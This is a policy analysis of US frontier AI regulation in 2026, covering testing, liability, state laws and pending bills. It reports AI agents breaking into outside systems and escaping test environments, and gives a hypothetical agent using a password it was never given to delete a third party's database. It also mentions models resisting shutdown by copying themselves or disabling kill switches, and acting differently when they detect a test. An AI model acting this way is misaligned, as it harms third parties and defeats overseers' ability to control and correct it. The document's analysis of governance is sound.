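- How many kinds of attack does it work for?
- How much skill and effort does it take to use?
- How easily can someone find out about it?

The Amazon technique would score low on the first of these criteria if Anthropic is right that weaker models could do the same work. Officials with access to secret intelligence might score it differently. A mandatory scheme would need a rule for settling such disagreements and a threshold for deciding which models to test.

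### The fear of slower innovation

Other critics think the order already goes too far. RealClearMarkets' *A Safety-Obsessed White House Threatens AI's American Future* (2026) objects that the order leaves the covered models, the criteria and the choice of partners undefined, and that this gives officials broad discretion to change the process later. RANE warned in June that limits on releases could slow American innovation and help Chinese rivals sell competing models.

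A 30-day review might delay a model by less than 30 days, because the government could test the model while the company prepares it for release. The America First Policy Institute estimates that in early 2026 the leading companies' internal models were about two months ahead of their public ones, partly because staff need weeks for this preparation. Testing and preparation would overlap less if companies had to submit something close to the finished version, as officials encouraged them to do.

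In its mid-2026 reports, CAISI judged two leading Chinese models to be six to eight months behind. Even a full month of review would be short compared with that gap, though the 90 days in the May draft would have been half of a six-month lead. An unexpected withdrawal is probably worse for a developer than either review period, because a company can plan a launch around a fixed review but not around a letter that takes effect the same evening.

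### Cyber capability as the only threshold

Hacking is the only ability the order names that can bring a model into the scheme. A model that could help a novice make a biological weapon would not be covered unless it was also good enough at hacking. Biden's revoked Executive Order 14110, by contrast, included biological weapons in its definition of the models that companies had to report. The leaked description of the framework refers more broadly to "national security risks", so officials may be able to consider other risks, but Rozen describes the finished tests as measures of hacking ability.

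CAISI covers some of the missing dangers through separate agreements with developers, also voluntary, that allow it to test for chemical and biological risks. The America First Policy Institute recommends adding benchmarks like the NSA's for such dangers once models become capable enough.

Loss of control is harder to add to the testing. A cyber benchmark measures whether a model can break into a computer when told to, but gives little information about whether it would do so without instructions. In July, two OpenAI models escaped a closed test environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face, which counted 17,600 hacking actions over five days, according to The Daily Signal. OpenAI might have learned from a high benchmark score how much damage the models could do, but not that they would escape the test environment.

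The review's timing leaves another gap. The government gets access before a developer releases a model to partners, but companies use new models internally for weeks or months before that. A model that its developer never planned to release would have no release date from which to count back 30 days. The America First Policy Institute therefore proposes that companies give the government access as soon as a model passes the threshold, whether or not they intend to sell it.

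The scheme does not cover harm to consumers. Data & Society's *Our Statement on the White House’s New Approach to AI Oversight* argues that laboratory tests of a few frontier models cannot protect people without further checks on how companies build and deploy AI. TMD's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* finds that the leaked contents leave out many of the main AI safety concerns. A hospital could not use the NSA's decision to judge whether a chatbot recommends the right dose, and a model could stay below the threshold only because it is bad at hacking.

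## Where do critics see accountability gaps, and what fills them?

An accountability gap exists when a harm occurs that nobody had a duty to prevent, disclose or pay for. Critics of the American approach point to five weaknesses that can produce such gaps. Courts, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and a few state laws partly make up for these weaknesses. But the state laws on frontier models deal mainly with disasters, and courts usually act after the damage, so the victim of a smaller accident may still have to bear the loss.

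Suppose a furniture shop uses an AI agent, built by a large developer, to maintain its website. The manager asks the agent to find out why the delivery dates are wrong. It finds an old password for the delivery company's server, logs in and deletes a database that it mistakes for a faulty copy. The delivery company loses $3 million. It has no contract with the developer and never chose to deal with an AI agent.

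OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI confirms in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that nobody had told the models to target it.

### Companies set their own risk tolerance

Suppose the developer's tests showed that the agent exceeded its permissions in one task out of 2,000, and the developer's managers found that acceptable. If customers give the agent ten million tasks a month, it will exceed its permissions 5,000 times a month. Most of those cases may be harmless, but the people harmed by the rest had no say in the decision. No general federal law required the developer to run the tests or achieve a particular result.

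*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a policy paper from November, contrasts this with nuclear facilities, which the government sorts into hazard categories, requiring safeguards for each. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), an advocacy group, joined other organisations in a September letter asking the Senate to let the government set binding safety standards. They wrote that companies "cannot be trusted with setting the rules that protect public safety".

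Those who favour leaving the choice to companies can reply that officials do not yet know the right limit. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) calls this an "evidence dilemma", because early rules can entrench ineffective policies while late ones leave people exposed. However, some developers no longer make that argument for their most advanced models. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (2026) asks governments to set safety and robustness standards and to require testing before release. A large company may also benefit from rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow, so its support does not prove that the rules are good.

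### Nobody independent has to check the tests

The AI RMF lets a company use its own staff as assessors. Six companies agreed to hire outside auditors in their September accord with the White House, but ARI and its allies object that such promises "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to" and want audits to be mandatory and independent. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* points out that the Pentagon stations its own staff inside weapons factories, whereas outside researchers usually examine an AI system after something has gone wrong.

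In the deleted database case, an auditor might have noticed that the developer had tested the agent only on networks with no forgotten passwords. But requiring audits would not guarantee that. An auditor chosen and paid by the developer has a reason to stay on good terms with it. Credit rating agencies had the same conflict before the 2008 financial crisis, when they gave top ratings to mortgage securities that later failed. Also, few people outside the companies can evaluate an advanced model, and Ziosi and colleagues say that even California needs to strengthen its evaluation capacity.

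### No general federal duty to report incidents

Nobody knows how many incidents companies have kept to themselves. ARI and its allies say that developers "have not been fully transparent about loss-of-control incidents with unreleased models". OpenAI did disclose the Hugging Face break-in, and Anthropic disclosed four of its own incidents, which defenders of voluntary reporting can cite as evidence that it works.

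Some existing reporting duties fall on the victim. If the delivery company is listed on a stock exchange, it must tell investors within four business days of concluding that the loss is material. If the agent exposed customers' personal data, state law may require the company to notify them. The developer knows most about why the agent behaved as it did but has no matching federal duty, so other developers could repeat the mistake without hearing of it.

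A reporting duty can discourage companies from looking for problems if every report invites a lawsuit. Aviation has reduced that risk. Pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation to a confidential system run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator, but there is no federal equivalent for AI.

### Responsibility divided between developer and deployer

The developer can argue that the shop should have restricted the agent's access, and the shop can argue that it could not have known the agent would use a password nobody had given it. Both may be partly right, and the delivery company cannot determine whom to sue from the AI RMF's statement that all AI actors share responsibility.

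Contracts often settle the question between the two businesses, but usually in favour of the stronger one. A developer's standard terms might limit its liability to what the customer paid in the previous year, perhaps $6,000. Those terms bind the shop but not the delivery company, which never signed them.

Courts can hold more than one company responsible. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal judge in California ruled in 2024 that Workday, which supplies software for screening job applicants, could face discrimination claims as an agent of the employers that used its software. The judge did not find that Workday had discriminated against anyone, but the ruling means a supplier cannot always escape such a claim by pointing out that its customer made the hiring decision.

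### No right to a remedy under a framework

Even if the developer had ignored every recommendation in the AI RMF, the delivery company could not sue it for that alone. A voluntary framework gives injured people no right to compensation, an apology or an explanation. Federal agencies must offer human review and appeal for some of their own uses of AI, but that does not help someone harmed by a private company.

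Supporters of the present system answer that NIST is a standards laboratory and was never meant to compensate anyone. They say compensation is the job of the courts, which have handled accidents involving trains, cars and medicines without a new framework for each. Whether courts can do the same for AI matters for safety as well as fairness, because how much a company spends on preventing harm depends partly on whether it expects to pay for it.

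### Why companies may spend too little on prevention

Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders an externality. Suppose better access controls would cost an AI developer $2 million a year and reduce the yearly chance of a serious accident from 5% to 1%. The accident would do $100 million of damage, $10 million of it to the developer and $90 million to other people. The controls are worth buying for society because they would prevent an average of $4 million in damage a year (4% of $100 million). But they would save the developer only $400,000 a year, so it has a financial reason not to buy them.

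Liability and reputation can change the result. If q is the share of other people's losses that the developer has to pay, and r is the business it would lose after an accident, in millions of dollars, the controls save it on average:

0.04 × (10 + 90q + r)

That figure reaches $2 million when 90q + r = 40. The developer would therefore buy the controls if it expected to pay at least 44% of the victims' losses, lose at least $40 million of business, or face a large enough combination of the two.

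Customer pressure and liability both have limits. Customers can punish a careless company only if they learn of the accident and have a better alternative. In 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all had models break into outside systems, so a customer leaving one of them over such an incident would not have found an obviously safer rival among the other three. The delivery company was not a customer, so it had no business to withdraw. A company with $50 billion in assets cannot pay for a $1 trillion disaster, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to prevent one.

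One argument against making developers pay for every harm is that they do not receive all the benefits of their products. If a model helps a hospital find tumours earlier, most of the gain goes to patients. A developer that had to pay for every harm but could not charge for every benefit might hold back products that do more good than damage. This is a reason to design liability rules carefully, but it does not justify ignoring a $2 million precaution that prevents $4 million in damage.

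### Negligence and product liability

To win a negligence case, the delivery company would have to show that the developer or the shop owed it a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and caused a loss for which the law allows compensation.

Courts sometimes judge reasonable care by comparing the cost of a precaution with the expected harm. Judge Learned Hand expressed this as a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing*, a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose and sank. By his test, the developer in the example above was careless, because the controls cost less than the harm they would have prevented. In *EFF’s AI Cybersecurity Policy Framework*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, McKinney and Python (2026) note that long-established security practices already apply to break-ins by AI. If so, a developer would find it hard to argue that the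 danger was too new to guard against.

The type of loss may be a bigger obstacle. Negligence law usually compensates injury to people and damage to property, but often not a stranger's purely financial loss. In 2019 California's Supreme Court held that businesses near a gas leak could not recover income they lost when residents moved away. The delivery company would argue that the agent damaged its property, the database, but courts have disagreed about whether data counts as property.

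Federal computer crime law offers little help. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets some hacking victims sue, but it is aimed at people who knowingly or intentionally break in, so it is a poor fit for harm that nobody intended. The act also expressly rules out claims under it for negligently designed software.

Product liability could make the case easier, since a maker can be liable for a defective product even if it took reasonable care, but it is unsettled whether software is a product. The leading AI cases concern chatbots and physical harm. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued a chatbot company and Google after her 14-year-old son's suicide. A federal judge in Florida ruled in May 2025 that most of the claims could go ahead. She treated the chatbot app as a product where the claims concerned its design, and she allowed a claim that Google had supplied a component. Allowing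 the component claim could extend liability beyond the company that deploys an app to the developer that supplies its model.

The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the design was defective. Such settlements compensate families but leave other companies without a ruling on what the law requires. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide sued for design defects, failure to warn and negligence. OpenAI denied responsibility and argued that their son had misused ChatGPT in breach of its terms.

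### The Federal Trade Commission's demands

The FTC can act without waiting for an injured person to sue. Its main statute prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. A company deceives its customers if it promises to test every model before release and then does not, so the FTC can enforce some voluntary promises. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial harm that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh.

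In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had sent subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). The investigation had begun that summer, and the agency reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to Axios (*The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026). Anthropic warned that the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to its models' design.

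A subpoena is a demand for evidence and does not mean that the company broke the law. It fills part of the disclosure gap because the company cannot simply withhold its incident records, though the public may never see them. The FTC also has limited power to punish. It generally cannot fine a company for a first deceptive or unfair act, and a 2021 Supreme Court ruling removed its quickest way to recover money for victims. It usually obtains an order governing the company's future conduct and can seek fines if the company violates it.

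### The suit to stop frontier development

On 12 November 2026 four non-profit groups, including the consumer organisation Public Citizen, asked a California court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing or releasing new AI models. Swenson's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reports that the complaint cites cyberattacks by AI systems and the companies' own warnings that the technology could one day destroy humanity. Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026) also alleges that the companies' systems spread biological weapons and cyberattacks.

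The groups rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the complaint lists five practices as unlawful, including developing superintelligence and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems. As of the day after the filing, no court had ruled on the allegations and no defendant had responded.

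The companies' public warnings are useful to the plaintiffs because they make it hard for the companies to say that the danger was unforeseeable. But the suit has several hurdles to clear:

- **Standing.** A private plaintiff must have lost money or property. In 2023 California's Supreme Court accepted that an organisation can meet this test by diverting staff time to respond to a threat, which may help the groups here.
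- **The lawfulness of development.** The companies can point out that California already regulates frontier models by requiring disclosure, which suggests that its legislature did not regard building them as unlawful.
- **The remedy.** A judge would have to decide which models count as too advanced and then supervise a halt at five companies, a task usually left to legislatures and regulators. Foreign developers could carry on.

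A victory would stop some future harm but would not compensate the delivery company, because private plaintiffs cannot recover damages under this law.

### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

State law imposes the most specific duties on frontier developers. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Its heaviest duties apply to "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, takes a similar approach.

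| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) |
|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Main target | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million |
| What they must publish | A framework for managing catastrophic risk, and a report on each new frontier model | A similar framework and reports |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
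| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |
| Who can seek the penalty | The state's attorney general | The state's attorney general |

Under SB 53, a large developer can be fined for breaking its own published framework. The law thus lets the company choose its own risk tolerance but makes that choice public and binding until the company revises it. Ziosi and colleagues call this "trust but verify" because companies design their own safeguards and officials check the companies' claims. SB 53 also protects employees who report catastrophic dangers, but it does not require an independent audit.

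The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A company must report a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury, so the deletion of the delivery company's database would not qualify. The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody, so OpenAI probably would have had to report it only if its models had deceived the company in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk.

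The penalties are small relative to the companies' revenue. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer just above the threshold and 0.005% for one with $20 billion. New York's legislature originally approved maximum fines of $10 million and $30 million. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and foreign laws by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), finds that the strictest state proposals failed, while more modest ones, close to what companies already did, became law. Supporters can reply that the laws' main purpose is to produce evidence. Ziosi and colleagues consider SB 53 a first step and expect stronger measures to follow.

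Applied to the deleted database, current law leaves most of the duties uncertain or absent.

| Step | Duty to test | Duty to disclose | Duty to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer releases the agent | No specific duty, but careless testing could support a negligence claim later | A public report, if the agent uses a new frontier model covered by SB 53 | None yet |
| The shop connects it to its systems | No specific duty, with the same risk of a later claim | None | None yet |
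| The agent deletes the database | Does not apply | Possibly the delivery company, to investors or customers | The developer or the shop, if a court finds negligence and accepts that the lost data was property |

### The federal campaign against state AI laws

Trump's December 2025 executive order tries to limit such state laws. It gave the Attorney General 30 days to create an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court. It also told the Commerce Department to list the state laws it considered onerous, and states with those laws could lose some federal broadband funding. Trump also asked his advisers to draft a national law that would override conflicting state rules, with exceptions for subjects such as child safety.

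An executive order cannot override a state law by itself. Preemption, the legal term for overriding state law, requires a federal statute or a regulation that Congress has authorised. Since Congress has passed no general AI law, the task force has to rely mainly on the Constitution. It could argue that a state burdens interstate trade when it regulates companies based elsewhere. In 2023 the Supreme Court rejected a broad version of that argument from pork producers, who had challenged a California rule on how farmers in other states must house pigs whose meat is sold in California.

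The campaign has had modest results so far. In April 2026 the Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's 2024 AI Act, arguing that the act violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. Colorado repealed and replaced the act the following month. The lawsuit may have contributed, but the state's politicians had been trying to revise the act since they passed it. The campaign has not removed SB 53, which California was still implementing in November, and Illinois has adopted a similar law, SB 315.

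Some supporters of preempting state AI laws are open to federal regulation. Londono's *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that a federal AI law could help both consumers and industry, but only if it replaces a costly patchwork of state rules. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI has proposed a "reverse federalism" in which Congress would write the main state frontier laws into federal law and then preempt the states. ARI and its allies would let states go beyond a federal minimum because they worry that Congress could trade strong state laws for weaker federal ones.

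The value of federal preemption depends on what replaces the state laws. Requiring a company to file the same report in three formats adds little safety. But a state may correct a federal mistake sooner than Congress can.

### The FRONTIER Act

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill, the Great American AI Act, that would have blocked states from regulating AI model development for three years. Industry, civil society and labour groups opposed it, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. LawAI, a research group on law and AI, called it the best attempt yet at a federal framework but said Congress should not pass it without narrower preemption and stronger federal powers.

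In July the two introduced the FRONTIER Act, which focuses on advanced models. *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) describes three levels of duties, each adding to the one before.

| Developer | Who qualifies | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Publish a report on each new model and report critical safety incidents |
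| Large frontier | Over the past 36 months, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework, and pay for a yearly independent audit |
| Very large frontier | Over the past 36 months, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Let a licensed verifier assess its safeguards continuously |

The bill would address several of these gaps. It would bar auditors and developers from having a financial interest in each other. The government would license the verifiers and could revoke a licence if their methods became obsolete. Any loss of control of a frontier model would count as a critical safety incident, even if nobody was hurt, so the bill would cover more than SB 53 in cases like the Hugging Face break-in. A violation could cost up to $1 million a day. If it continued for a full year, the total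 could reach $365 million, or about 11% of average yearly AI spending for a company just above the highest threshold.

The Secretary of Commerce could also restrict or suspend a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90. The developer would have a right to a fast hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order. The developer could then go to court. Federal officials could restrict a frontier model for that kind of risk only on these grounds and through this procedure. A developer in Anthropic's position in June would at least have known the reasons for the order and where to contest it.

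The standard for acceptable risk is a weak point. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) treats safeguards as adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of probability and size. Suppose a model was expected to produce $500 billion in benefits and had a 1% chance of causing a $10 trillion disaster. The expected loss would be $100 billion, so the model could pass. Many people would reject that trade-off, particularly if the people who benefited were not the ones at risk.

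The bill would also let officials raise the thresholds for coverage but not lower them. If engineers learned to build an equally dangerous model with less computation, Congress would have to change the law to cover it. States could not impose new duties on audits, transparency or incident reports for catastrophic frontier risks, and the summary gives no end date for that restriction. But the bill would preserve generally applicable state laws, so the delivery company could still sue for negligence.

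Opponents of regulation object instead that continuous outside assessment could slow development and expose trade secrets. The sponsors tried to limit delays by requiring this assessment only for the largest developers. To protect trade secrets, they allow companies to remove them from published reports, though the verifiers would see everything.

### A kill switch and other proposals

The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced on 23 July, would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to slow down, suspend or shut them down. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Lieu's office, explains that the Secretary of Homeland Security could order those steps after consulting other officials. According to the legislation tracker PolicyRisk, the bill would apply to companies with at least $500 million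 in related yearly revenue and require them to report incidents within 15 days. Violating an emergency order could cost a company $20 million a day. A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, and the Secretary would have five days to decide.

Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* warns that a capable model may resist being switched off by copying itself elsewhere, hiding its motives or disabling the switch. A switch is also of little use once other people have downloaded the model's weights. A false alarm could lead an official to shut down a service that hospitals depend on. These objections don't justify having no switch, but they mean that companies would need to test it regularly and prepare for its use. In the database example, the switch would probably have come too late, because a deletion can take seconds.

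Moran also introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act in June, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026). It would require developers to report safety incidents involving their models. Its success would depend on defining "incident" broadly enough to include the deleted database, but not so broadly that reports of trivial errors could overwhelm officials.

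The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025 is stricter. According to the text on congress.wiki, the bill would set up an evaluation programme at the Energy Department and prohibit the release of an advanced system whose developer had not complied with the programme's requirements. Fines would start at $1 million a day. Developers would legally have to test before release, but new products would also depend on how quickly a single department worked, and critics of licensing fear that this kind of dependence would cause delays.

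Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) describes senators' talks in the autumn about a "duty of care", under which the Secretary of Commerce could demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the draft would also let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws. A duty of care can adapt as technology changes, but the "reasonable" standard gives developers little guidance in advance and officials considerable discretion.

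Few of these proposals would make it easier for victims to get compensation. One exception is a draft that a House Democrat released in October to help people harmed by AI sue developers, as reported in Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. An earlier Senate bill, the AI LEAD Act of 2025, would classify AI systems as products for liability purposes, which would remove one uncertainty from cases like *Garcia*. The argument against such bills is that fear of lawsuits could keep useful products off the market, especially those of small companies that cannot afford a long trial.

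### The November framework

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* names no author or issuing organisation. It proposes three measures modelled on the government's treatment of nuclear material, dangerous germs and weapons:

1. Federal agencies would publish a hazard scale for AI within six months, with required safeguards for each level. The scale would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control.
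2. Federal examiners would work inside the companies that build the most advanced models, with full access to facilities and models.
3. AI for high-risk military and intelligence work would need documented risk assessments and independent tests. A contractor that knowingly hid a serious risk could face civil liability.

The third measure responds to *Boyle v. United Technologies*, a 1988 Supreme Court decision that few other proposals mention. Under that decision, a military contractor can often avoid liability for a design defect if it followed the government's reasonably precise specifications and warned of the dangers it knew about. The paper argues that such protections, written for traditional equipment, can shield AI companies even from the consequences of risks they should have anticipated.

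The comparison with nuclear material is limited because a model's abilities are harder to measure than an amount of uranium. They depend on the tools and instructions the user gives the model, and some models behave differently when they detect a test. Six months is a short time to agree on a scale for measuring these abilities. Examiners inside a company also need to be willing to act. Federal supervisors had identified weaknesses at Silicon Valley Bank well before it collapsed in 2023, but the Federal Reserve's own review found that they had not done enough to make the bank fix them.

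The proposed examiners would look only at national security, so they would have no reason to investigate the delivery company's database. The liability rule would help only if the furniture shop were working for the Pentagon.

None of the main bills had become law by early December 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the FRONTIER Act's last action as referral to two House committees on the day it was introduced. Unfinished bills lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats won control of Congress in November and have stressed the need to regulate AI, as Swenson reports, but Trump could still veto any bill they pass.
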